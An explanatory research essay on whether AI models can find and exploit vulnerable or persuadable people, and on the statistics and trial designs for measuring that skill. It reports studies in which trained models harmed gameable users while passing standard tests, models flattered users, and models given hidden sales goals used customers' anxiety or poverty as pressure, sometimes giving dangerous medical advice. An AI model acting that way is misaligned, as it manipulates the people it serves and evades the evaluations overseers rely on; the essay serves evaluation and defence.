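The colour test shows that the training doesn't depend on an understanding of vulnerability. The model learns whichever user traits go with approval, so someone checking only how it treats distressed or gullible users could miss the targeting. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed the learning by making the model more careful.

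But gameable users are much easier to find when they make up half the population than when they make up 2%. If a harmful answer gains as many rating points from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else, it raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. In an evenly mixed population, any clue that a user is gameable is enough. At 2%, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The original profiles were probably that informative, but a slightly odd opening message wouldn't be. So the 2% result and the results without the telling description are each solid, but together they don't show that a model would find a rare group from faint clues.

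The study is also limited because the small model being trained played most of the users, and the researchers decided which users would reward harm. They found that harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these too date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's models. A stronger model might detect subtler clues, and its safety training might be harder to undo.

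### Why the usual tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models three standard tests. The first checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user hints at a different one. The second checks whether it praises an argument or poem more when the user likes it. The third counts toxic completions of unfinished sentences. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as it had before training.

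These tests report an average, which hides harm to a small group. If a model encouraged every gameable user and nobody else, a test with the same mix of users would show harm in only 2% of conversations. Reporting the groups separately would show a rate of 100% for gameable users and 0% for everyone else. The standard tests were even less likely to reveal this harm, because their prompts contained none of the traits that triggered the harmful answers.

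Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though, because scores often barely moved even for models trained entirely on gameable users. Agreeing with someone about a quiz answer is quite different from encouraging them to gamble, so a test of one may be a poor measure of the other. Adding standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the models' test scores but hardly reduced the harm in the therapy conversations.

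Language models acting as judges recognised the harmful therapy replies, but to do so they needed to read conversations like those used in training, which outsiders don't have.

### Ratings from real users

A real product has undergone similar training, though without any sign of targeting. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it in April 2025. The update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signals, and it believes this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test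 for sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a general change in behaviour and gives no evidence that the model flattered some users more than others. OpenAI did find cases in which the chatbot's memory of a user made the flattery worse. Williams and colleagues put their profiles in memory, so it would be a natural place to look for targeting.

Two other teams found that training on real users' approval rewards superficial habits. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to attract "Love Reactions". The one trained hardest began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers chat models in commercial use, reports that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. Its team stopped training directly on predicted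 ratings and used them only as one of several scores for ranking replies.

*Who's in Charge?* examined conversations with Claude that users had rated, looking for replies that could distort users' beliefs or make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a thumbs-up more often than average. So at least some real users, like the gameable users, seem to reward answers that may not be good for them.

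### A hidden sales goal

A model could come to exploit vulnerable people through its instructions as well as its training. A business that puts an assistant on its website can give it a sales target in instructions that customers never see. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave such targets to 15 models and collected 619,600 replies, covering 540 everyday decisions in areas such as health, travel and insurance.

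For each two-option decision, the researchers first asked the model 20 times which option it would recommend. They kept the decision only if the model clearly preferred one option, then made the other the hidden goal. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

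Some assistants would push the voucher on anybody, so Jiang and colleagues paired each customer with another who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Two language models judged whether each reply used what the customer had disclosed as a reason or as pressure to choose the goal. If e is the share of replies that did so, the targeting effect is

τ = (e with goal − e without goal, vulnerable customers) − (e with goal − e without goal, matched customers)

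Suppose a sales goal raises the share from 3% to 21% among customers who are short of money, and from 2% to 10% among those who are not. Then τ = 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. This difference-in-differences analysis, like Kalla and Broockman's check on canvassing, removes the effect that the goal has on both groups. The share can rise among customers who are not short of money because an assistant can argue that someone with plenty of money may as well buy the upgrade.

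The table gives the effects in percentage points. In the "hide it" columns, the model also had instructions to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser. Anyone can download the nine open models, but the six closed ones run only on their developers' systems.

| Customer disclosed | Matched customer | Open models, goal only | Open models, hide it | Closed models, goal only | Closed models, hide it |
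|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great anxiety | Calm | 6.7 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Very little money | Money no issue | 10.4 | 10.2 | 9.0 | 14.9 |
| Little knowledge of the subject | Some detailed knowledge | −3.4 | −0.7 | −6.8 | −1.5 |
| Nobody to talk to | Family and friends to ask | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.6 | −2.0 |

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do so. The plain goal instruction did not mention the customer's weaknesses, so the models came up with these arguments themselves. Under that instruction, the effects of distress and money trouble were well beyond chance, with 95% ranges for the open models of 5.2 to 8.2 points for distress and 8.3 to 12.4 points for money. Another version promised 100 points for each success and asked the model to consider what the customer "believes, wants and fears". With that version, the open models'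 effects rose to 11.6 points for distress and 15.8 for money. This is less surprising, because the wording nearly invites the models to look for a weak spot.

Models exploited users' knowledge more often than their ignorance. One possible reason is that flattery helps to sell. For example, a model can tell a customer who understands cars that they don't need an inspection. Users' isolation made little difference, although replies that did exploit it often presented the company as a source of support.

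Some of the replies were dangerous. One Gemini model advised an anxious customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home instead of going to an emergency room. Another encouraged a waiter who was short of money to stop taking antibiotics on the fourth day of a ten-day course.

The type of goal also mattered. When the open models had to sell something more expensive or faster, distress raised exploitation by 14.5 points and money trouble raised it by 5.7. When they had to talk the customer out of a protection, such as an inspection or a second opinion, distress raised it by 1.7 points and money trouble by 12.7. Skipping an inspection does save money, so some of these replies contain a true argument. They are still troubling because the models had recommended the protection until someone gave them a reason not to.

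Two GPT models showed no significant positive targeting. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instructions, which left little room for differences between users. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% of replies under the plain instruction, but its effect for money trouble was −6.7 points. In one case it advised a customer short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Newer models are not always better. The newest Gemini model in the test had effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 points for money trouble.

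These percentages count replies that use a customer's situation as an argument. They don't measure whether vulnerable customers were steered towards the goal more often than others, because an assistant can push just as hard on a calm customer with different arguments. Every vulnerable customer disclosed the trouble in a sentence, and most of Williams and colleagues' gameable users had a revealing profile or message, so neither experiment shows whether a model could identify such people in a large group of users.

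### When richer customers get the worse deal

In other tests, models recommended expensive options more often to people who seemed rich. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models advise simulated travellers on flights, with instructions that favoured sponsored airlines but did not require the models to recommend them. The models recommended a more expensive sponsored flight to 64.1% of travellers with high social status and 48.6% of those with low status. Gemini 3 Pro did so for 74% of high-status travellers and 27% of low-status ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so at nearly the same rate for both groups.

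This is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' result. A model can recommend an expensive option to poor customers less often and still use their poverty as an argument when it does recommend one. A poor customer also has an obvious reason to refuse an expensive flight, but not to refuse a suggestion that seems to save money.

Some products mainly attract vulnerable customers. When Wu and colleagues made the sponsor a harmful service, such as a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended it 71% of the time in reply to a relevant question. The people who ask about such loans are mostly short of money already, so the model doesn't have to identify them as vulnerable. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models and found that all of them stopped favoring sponsored products when the user briefly asked for a table. It treats harmful products as an exception, a problem that users'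 own precautions don't solve.

Models can treat people differently even when nobody is selling anything. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as personal assistants with access to an invented user's profile or emails. Given the same request, eight models systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for health insurance.

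When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones from the same list, a gap that a preference for better seats can't explain. For most of the capable models, stating a maximum price nearly closed the gap. Hiding financial details also largely removed it, whereas hiding other facts, such as the user's job, usually did not. When models had only the emails, the gap in flight prices averaged a third of its size with the profile. One small model, GPT-5-nano, found the financial information but hardly used it in its recommendations, so a model can identify a user's circumstances without acting on them.

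### Can an outsider detect it?

A regulator or consumer group usually sees a conversation but not the company's instructions. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the conversation alone is enough by training small language models to classify replies. They trained these classifiers only on replies from the open models under the plain instruction, since an auditor could produce these without help.

The best detector correctly classified 79% of replies when half were ordinary sales talk and half were sales talk that exploited a disclosure. Accuracy rose to 83% when the detector was also given the customer's message. Larger language models without special training classified at most 62% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector was just as accurate on replies from GPT and Gemini models, which it had not previously been given.

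For the open models, the detector missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% for the matched customers, possibly because sympathetic and manipulative sentences can share most of their words. The detector also did worse on vulnerabilities missing from its training data, with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained on all four.

Exploitative replies are also rarer in practice than in a balanced test. They made up 9.1% of the open models' replies when the models were given no goal or a plain one. Among 1,000 such replies, 91 would be exploitative, and one of the better detectors would flag about 93, 61 of them correctly. That is accurate enough to choose conversations for a person to read, but not to penalise a company automatically.

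Proving that the company asked for it is harder still. When models were instructed to hide their goal, detectors trained on plain instructions barely detected whether they had one, with an AUC of 0.61 for open models and 0.53 for closed ones. Two people who tried the same task on 50 replies got 56% and 66% right. Training on several kinds of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the AUC for closed models to 0.84. But a single conversation can show only that an assistant exploited a weakness. Finding out whether it treats vulnerable customers differently requires comparing them with similar customers who aren't vulnerable.

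### Evidence from real people

The experiments by Williams and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues involved no real customers, so they don't show whether people would give in. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% would have chosen that option anyway, the share would rise to between 56% and 67%. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of 10,101 participants, found that models that try to manipulate more often aren't necessarily better at it.

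*Who's in Charge?* used Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations between Claude and real users from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their judgments and decisions. Users who seemed more vulnerable were also more likely to show signs that this had happened, such as regret over a message Claude had written for them.

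This could mean that Claude treats vulnerable people worse, but they also bring it different problems. The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. A person in crisis is more likely to ask whether to leave a partner than how to fix a program. The same model also rated the user's vulnerability and the risk from the same transcript, so an alarming conversation could have raised both ratings.

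## How can skill at choosing targets be scored?

A finished randomised trial of a message can show whether a model would have chosen the right people, provided the model ranked the participants without seeing how they responded. No one can observe the message's effect on an individual, so the score has to come from groups. Predicting who will act is a different skill from identifying whom the message will influence, although it is easier to check.

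### Why predicting outcomes is the wrong score

The charity's list has 1,000 regular donors, 1,000 lapsed donors and 8,000 strangers. Regular donors are the most likely to give, but a call makes the most difference to lapsed donors. One model ranks regular donors first, then lapsed donors, then strangers. A second model ranks lapsed donors above regular ones. If the charity called everyone and scored the models on predicting who gave, the first model would score higher, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.87. But calling the first model's top 1,000 people would bring in only 20 extra gifts, while calling the second model's top 1,000 would bring in 150.

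Many companies try to keep customers by predicting who is most likely to leave and sending those people an offer. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested this practice in two field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal notices, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East offered some customers extra credit by text. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*, choosing customers by estimated sensitivity to the offer, instead of by risk of leaving, cut the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the likely leavers made customers more likely to leave. Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”*, explains that these comparisons are simulations based on the experiments' data.

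Athey and colleagues used their trial of student-aid reminders in the same way. For 2017, they estimated how many students would have filed by the deadline if only half had received reminders, under different ways of choosing that half.

| Students who get reminders | Share who file | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0% |
| The half least likely to file anyway | About 38.5% | Under a third |
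| A random half | About 40% | 50% |
| The half with the highest effects according to a causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half chosen by the best policy, which starts with students who have a middling chance of filing | About 42% | About 75% |

Starting with the people most likely to file worked well and starting with those least likely to file worked badly, but both approaches used the same predictions. Athey and colleagues therefore could not have learned which group to start with by scoring how accurately those predictions identified who would file.

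### The effect among the top-ranked people

Suppose the charity tests its appeal on 2,000 people, half of whom are randomly chosen to hear it. Everyone rates their willingness to give from 0 to 100, before and after. On average, the appeal raises the rating by 4 points. A model has ranked all 2,000 people in advance, and its top fifth contains 200 people who heard the appeal and 200 who didn't. Both groups start from the same average rating, which rises by 9 points among those who heard the appeal and by 3 among those who didn't, so the effect in the top fifth is 6 points.

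Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, call the excess over the average effect the targeting operator characteristic, or TOC. For the top fraction u of a ranking,

TOC(u) = effect in the top fraction u − effect in everyone

Here TOC(0.2) = 6 − 4 = 2 points. The earlier gain formula predicts this quantity for a ranking of a given accuracy. If a ranking is useless, its top fifth is no different from a random fifth, so the TOC is zero apart from noise.

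The comparison is fair because the model ranked people using only facts from before the trial, which means a coin toss still decided who in the top fifth heard the appeal. The score doesn't depend on how the ranking was made, so it can compare a language model, a conventional uplift model and a fundraiser's hunch.

### How many people a trial needs

Two points may be nothing but luck. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the 6-point effect is

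20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2 points

The 95% range for the effect therefore runs from about 2 to 10 points, which includes the average effect of 4. The standard error of the excess over that average is about 1.8 points, so a useless ranking would do at least this well about 13% of the time. The charity has learned almost nothing about its model, although 2,000 people is a reasonable sample for estimating the average effect.

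The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, so to cut it from 2 points to 0.5, the charity would need 16 times as many people, or about 32,000. The standard error is larger for smaller groups. The top 1% of 2,000 people is 20 people, and the standard error of the effect among them is about 9 points.

Using people's first ratings can reduce the number of people the trial needs. Much of the spread in the final ratings exists because some people were more willing to give from the start. The charity can predict each person's final rating from their first one and compare only the differences between actual and predicted ratings. If the correlation between first and final ratings is about 0.87, the spread falls to 10 points and 8,000 people are enough. At a correlation of 0.6, the spread falls only to 16 points and the trial still needs about 20,500 people.

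The reduction in test data can be much smaller. Bokelmann and Lessmann (2022), in *Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data*, found that adjustments of this kind reduced the data required by about 10%. They also explain that the predictions should come from a model fitted on other people, or the adjustment can bias the result. A language model can also supply the predictions, and *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a way to use them without biasing the estimated effect.

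When effects are weak, scoring a model's choice of targets takes a very large trial. Suppose effects on voting intention have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, as Coppock and colleagues estimated for campaign advertisements. If a model's ranking of people correlates with those effects at 0.2, the average effect in the top-ranked fifth would be 0.56 points above the overall average. With voters split evenly between two candidates, a trial would need about a million people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If adjusting for people's earlier answers halved the unexplained spread in voting intention, the trial would need about 250,000. A null result from a trial of a few thousand people is therefore poor evidence that a model can't choose targets.

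### Uplift curves and the Qini coefficient

A single cut-off, such as the top fifth, ignores the rest of the ranking. An uplift curve repeats the calculation for every possible cut-off. The horizontal axis shows the share of people approached, starting from the top of the ranking, and the vertical axis shows the total gain from approaching them. A good ranking gives a curve that bulges above the straight line produced by choosing people at random.

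The Qini curve is the version marketers use most. For the k people at the top of the ranking, its height is

Q(k) = treated people's total − controls' total × (number treated ÷ number of controls)

For the charity's top fifth, this is 200 × 9 − 200 × 3 = 1,200 points. A random fifth would give an expected 200 × 4 = 800 points.

The slope of the curve at each depth shows the average response of the people there. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* interprets a rising stretch as persuadable people, a flat one as sure things and lost causes, and a falling one as people the treatment puts off. Its interpretation of flat stretches is too confident, because a stretch would also be flat if it contained equal numbers of people like Ruth, whom the call persuades, and people like Karl, whom it drives away.

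The Qini coefficient is a single number, the area between the curve and the straight line for random choice. The table compares two invented rankings of the same people to show what can be lost by reducing the curve to one number. For simplicity, it uses the true effects, without noise. The gain is how much more effect a ranking produces than approaching the same number of people at random, averaged over everyone on the list.

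| Share approached | Ranking A: effect | Ranking A: gain | Ranking B: effect | Ranking B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 4.5 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Rankings A and B both have a Qini coefficient of 0.4. A sorts the whole list moderately well, while B puts a very responsive fifth of people first but doesn't distinguish among the rest. A persuader who can approach only a fifth of the list should prefer B, and one who can approach three-fifths should prefer A.

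The Qini coefficient may also be unreliable when the outcome is a rating or a sum of money instead of a yes or no. Li (2026), in *UpliftBench*, compared scores on 100 simulated versions of a dataset in which the true effects are known. Of two models, the one with the more accurate effect estimates scored higher with the Qini coefficient only 52% of the time, compared with 73% for the area under a curve based on differences between averages. The problem did not clearly appear in two other families of datasets with such outcomes, and Li can't say what causes it.

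The two scores differ in that the Qini curve gives more weight to depths that contain more treated people. *We Have It Covered* (2025) points out that under random assignment the treated share hardly changes with depth, so the two curves have nearly the same shape. Li's simulated datasets had 672 people, of whom only 19% received the treatment. A large trial with half its participants treated should have less of the problem, but reporting both scores takes little extra work.

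### Rank-weighted average treatment effects

Yadlowsky and colleagues treat the Qini coefficient as one member of a family, the rank-weighted average treatment effects (RATE). Each is a weighted sum of the TOC over all cut-offs:

RATE = ∫₀¹ α(u) · TOC(u) du

The weights α(u) determine how much each part of the ranking counts. With α(u) = u, the formula gives the Qini coefficient. With α(u) = 1, it gives the AUTOC, the area under the TOC curve, which puts much more weight than the Qini coefficient on the people at the very top of the ranking. In the table, the AUTOC is 1.17 for A and 1.61 for B, so it separates two rankings that the Qini coefficient could not.

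An evaluator can check whether a score could be due to luck by recomputing it on many random halves of the participants and seeing how much it varies. In simulations with 400 people, Yadlowsky and colleagues found that the AUTOC was better at detecting a good ranking when only about a tenth of people responded to the treatment, and the Qini coefficient was better when half or more did. They recommend starting with the AUTOC if in doubt. The AUTOC also suits a persuader whose budget covers only a small share of a long list.

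Yadlowsky and colleagues applied the AUTOC to two trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment, with 9,069 and 4,535 patients. None of the five ways of ranking patients they tested, which included standard scores for the risk of heart disease, did significantly better than chance in either trial. The benefit may have hardly varied between patients, or even trials of this size may have been too small to show the variation. Other researchers had reported such variation in the same trials. After corresponding with them, Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that problems in methods or reporting undermined some of those findings.

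They did find differences with far more data, from 320,000 people in a set of online advertising trials released by Criteo. They tested two rankings, one by the ads' predicted effect and one by how likely people were to visit the advertiser's site anyway. Both did better than chance. The ranking by effect had a 25% higher AUTOC for visits, but the Qini coefficients were about the same because its advantage was in the top tenth of people ranked. Ranking people by likely outcome can therefore work nearly as well as ranking them by effect.

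Both rankings were scored on the same people, so much of the luck affected both scores equally. The difference between the scores can therefore be estimated more precisely than either score alone, which helps an evaluator judge whether a language model beats a simple rule.

### The value of a choice on a fixed budget

A persuader with time for 400 calls wants to know what would happen if the model chose the 400. Let π(x) be 1 if the model would approach a person with characteristics x, and 0 if not. The value of its selection rule is the average outcome if everyone followed it:

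V(π) = E[π(X) · Y(1) + (1 − π(X)) · Y(0)]

Some people in the finished trial happened to get what the rule would have given them. In the charity's trial, these are the 200 people in the top fifth who heard the appeal and the 800 people lower down who didn't. Because a coin toss decided who heard the appeal, each of them can stand for two people. The weighted average of their outcomes estimates V. Athey and colleagues' figures for students who would have filed come from a refined version of this calculation.

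*Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019) recommends comparing a rule with random treatment of the same share of people. Otherwise a rule can look better just because it treats more people. In the charity's trial, approaching the top fifth would raise the average rating on the whole list by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points, and approaching a random fifth would raise it by 0.8. The ranking therefore adds 0.4 points, a third of the 1.2-point gain.

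A good ranking isn't enough if the persuader has no fixed budget and wants to approach everyone the message would help. That choice depends on where the predicted effects cross zero, which ranking scores don't measure. In Li's tests on data from a job-training programme, choosing a model by its Qini coefficient led to decisions no better than choosing a model at random. Adjusting the cut-off removed 81% of the resulting loss, and with a fixed budget the problem disappeared. Bokelmann and Lessmann point out that if some people cost more to approach than others, the persuader needs to know the size of each effect as well as the order.

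### Errors that flatter a model

An evaluator who chooses the cut-off after seeing the results will exaggerate the model's skill. Suppose the appeal moves everyone by exactly 4 points, so that no ranking can help. In the trial of 2,000 people, the estimated effect has a standard error of 4 points in the top 5% and 2 points in the top 20%. If the evaluator reports the larger of the two estimates, the reported effect will average 5.4 points. Trying more cut-offs, or several models, increases the exaggeration.

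The simplest remedy is to fix the cut-off in advance. *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning* (2023) instead gives a lower limit on the effect that holds for all cut-offs at once. The evaluator can then pick the cut-off where this limit is highest without invalidating the result.

A model trained on data from a trial also needs to be tested on people outside that training data. Athey and colleagues divided the students into ten parts and ranked the students in each part with a model trained on the other nine. Yadlowsky and colleagues chose one setting of their Criteo models using the test data. With 12 options and 320,000 people, they judged the resulting bias negligible, but it might not be negligible with 2,000 people.

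Regression to the mean can make a model look better at choosing targets than it is. People who give an unusually low first rating, perhaps because they are in a bad mood, tend to give a higher one next time whatever happens in between. If the model ranks these people highest, their ratings will rise even without the appeal, which could explain why the charity's controls rose by 3 points. An evaluator who looked only at people who heard the appeal would credit the appeal with 9 points instead of 6.

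The estimated effects also regress toward the average, because a group that looks very responsive in one trial usually looks that way partly by chance. If the true effects in groups of this size vary around the average of 4 points with a standard deviation of only 1 point, the best guess for the charity's top fifth is 4.4 points, not 6. Athey and colleagues compared the predicted differences between students with the real ones. Depending on the year and the data, a predicted difference of 10 points corresponded to a real one of about 5.5 to 8 points.

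Ceiling effects are harder to notice. People with high first ratings have little room to rise, like the voters who were already certain to vote. A model that ranks people with low first ratings highest will therefore seem to have found the most susceptible people, even though a ranking based on the first rating alone would do just as well.

The choice of scale can reverse a ranking. If an appeal raises one person's gift from $10 to $20 and another's from $100 to $120, the second increase is larger in dollars but smaller as a percentage. In *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation*, Feng, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained models on the logarithm of sales, which favours people like the first donor. They warn that the resulting ranking may not match a ranking by money.

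A language model's training data may also include information about the trial. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* found that language models can use their training to predict outcomes, such as which papers will attract more citations. This helps reduce noise, but it invalidates a test of skill if the training data included the trial's own results. A summary saying that an appeal worked best on older women is enough for a model to produce a good ranking, even without data on individual participants. Li uses Hillstrom, a public email marketing trial with 64,000 customers, as do Feng and colleagues, and a current language model's training data may well include descriptions of it.

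Even if a trial is unpublished, a model can learn its results from information about people that was recorded after the message went out. Feng and colleagues, who work on pricing at the Chinese retailer JD.com, give the example of a product description to which someone adds the word "clearance" after a discount. For the charity, it might be a caller's note that a person agreed to give. A model that reads such notes will put people who were called and gave at the top, above those who were called and refused. The top fifth will then show a huge effect even if the call persuaded nobody. Feng and colleagues developed a penalty for models that rely on such clues, but they acknowledge that it can't make information from after the treatment valid input. The charity can avoid the problem if, before tossing the coin, it saves everything the model will read.

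## How could a test of target selection be run safely?

To test whether a model can choose targets, researchers must learn who is easiest to influence, without harming those people or leaving behind a list of their names. They can answer part of the question with invented people or existing data, which is cheaper and less risky than a new trial. The table lists five designs, starting with the cheapest.

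| Design | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a model to rank people by how easily someone could exploit them | Whether the model agrees | Whether it could do this well with real people |
| Have a model infer traits from text | Whether it can read facts that might help with selection | Whether those facts predict who responds |
| Have a model search an invented population | Whether it can find susceptible people from clues of a chosen difficulty | Whether real people give such clues |
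| Have a model rank the participants of a finished trial | Whether a real message had more effect on the people it ranks highest | What it could do with richer data, such as chat logs |
| Run a new trial on people the model picks | How much its choices add to the effect of a message | How people respond outside a study, with more at stake |

### Tests without new participants

An evaluator can check whether a model complies with requests to select targets using only invented profiles and several versions of one request. The evaluator could ask for the 50 people a charity's appeal would influence most, the 50 a bank should warn about fraud first, and the 50 who would be easiest to cheat. If the evaluator sets each invented person's susceptibility in advance, they can also detect a model that agrees but does the work badly. If a model ranks people well for the bank but at random when asked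 who is easiest to cheat, it has a skill that it isn't using for the harmful request.

Testing whether a model can infer traits takes only slightly more resources, but real profiles are sensitive. According to *SPARC* (2026), Staab and colleagues did not release their 520 Reddit profiles. Other researchers later built a public substitute, SynthPAI, with more than 7,800 comments that language models wrote as invented people. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) compared how well people and models inferred 12 attributes from posts with text and images. People were right 36% of the time on average, and every model did better.

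A model should also beat a simple baseline. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Gemini identified the correct age bracket for 41% of people from the ads they had seen, while always guessing the most common bracket was correct for 21%.

In an invented population, the evaluator sets each person's susceptibility, so no control group is necessary. The model might get 1,000 profiles, a limit of 50 approaches and permission to chat with some of the people first. The evaluator can then make susceptible people rarer, or their clues fainter, until the model fails. This design could test whether a model can find a rare group from faint clues, which Williams and colleagues' experiments left open. It is also the only one of the five designs that could safely include targets with dementia or severe debt.

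Researchers have already built some of the parts for such a test. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) simulates people who are susceptible to particular styles of argument and uses a language model to judge how human they seem. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) simulates victims of attempts to extract private information, to help detect such attempts.

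The clues in simulated profiles may be unrealistic. If one language model writes the profiles, another may find the susceptible people only because both models share the same stereotypes, such as that lonely people are gullible. Simulated people can also change how a model behaves. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than in real ones. As a compromise, Moore and colleagues had real people play the targets but assigned their preferences, such as liking safe language models and disliking fast development.

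Finished trials already contain real people's responses, so using them costs little more than the computing. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) describes a method in which a language model uses tables or text recorded beforehand to predict participants' outcomes with and without the treatment. The method is meant to estimate the average effect more precisely, but the same predictions could rank the participants by susceptibility. An ethics committee should review this use of the data, because the participants agreed to a study of a message and may never have agreed to be ranked this way.

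### A new trial

Suppose 20,000 adults join a study and agree to let a model read certain information about them. A selector is anything that picks people from this pool, such as a language model, a simple rule or a lottery. The trial would run as follows:

1. The researchers save each person's information under a random code and add nothing to it afterwards.
2. Each selector picks 4,000 people.
3. For everyone whom at least one selector picked, a coin toss decides whether they read a fixed 150-word appeal for a charity or no appeal.
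4. Each of these people gets a £1 bonus and chooses how much of it to give to the charity.
5. For each selector, the researchers take the average gift from its picks who read the appeal and subtract the average gift from its picks who did not.

The appeal is always the same, so selectors' results can differ only because of luck or whom they chose. Because some people see no appeal, a model can't do well just by picking generous people. Each person gets only one coin toss, so someone picked by two selectors counts for both. Two selectors can therefore be compared only on the people that one picked and the other didn't.

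All the groups take part at the same time. Jacobs-Harukawa tested one group after the other, and the *Supplementary Information to Does Micro-targeting Work?* acknowledges that the time of day could have biased the result.

The donation task comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. The uncertainty around the 21 pence estimate implies that gifts had a standard deviation of about 40 pence.

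With that spread, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-pence difference between two selectors with no picks in common. Detecting a modest advantage would need a larger trial, since 5 pence is about three-quarters of the professional fundraisers' whole effect. But the cost is manageable: a trial with three selectors would cost at most £44,000 in wages and bonuses if sharing information and taking the test each took five minutes at £12 an hour.

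People in a study read the appeal because they are paid to, and such conditions can make a large difference to its effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a chatbot argued for eight weeks against participants' views on an economic policy, but only when the topic arose naturally and without making its purpose clear. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation.

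Outside a study, the best targets may be the people who choose to read an appeal, but a trial that makes everyone read it can't identify them. The researchers could instead send the appeal as a message that participants are free to ignore, and include everyone who was sent it in the analysis, whether or not they read it.

### Information, baselines and refusals

The model should rank the participants several times, with more information each time. It could start with demographic facts such as age and region, then add public posts, then chat histories. People who hand over months of chats probably differ from people who don't, so the researchers should compare these rankings only among participants who shared all three kinds of data.

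Choosing people by lottery shows how well the appeal works without any targeting. Choosing by age alone is a useful second baseline because anyone can do it, and a model that has only learned a stereotype about older people may do no better.

A regression on the same data must be fitted to earlier responses, so the researchers would first test the appeal on a separate group. The language model should rank people once without those results and once with them. If only the regression used them, it could outperform the model because it had more information. A model that can write and run code could also fit the regression itself.

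Human experts also need a fair chance. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the professional fundraisers received the topics a week in advance for the test on political attitudes, could win prizes of up to £1,000, and earned £140 an hour. At that rate, one expert spending a minute on each of 20,000 profiles would take 333 hours and cost almost £47,000. An expert could instead pick 100 people from a sample of 500, but the estimated effect among those 100 would have a standard error of 8 pence, too large to be useful. It would be better for experts to study a sample and write a rule that software could apply to the whole pool.

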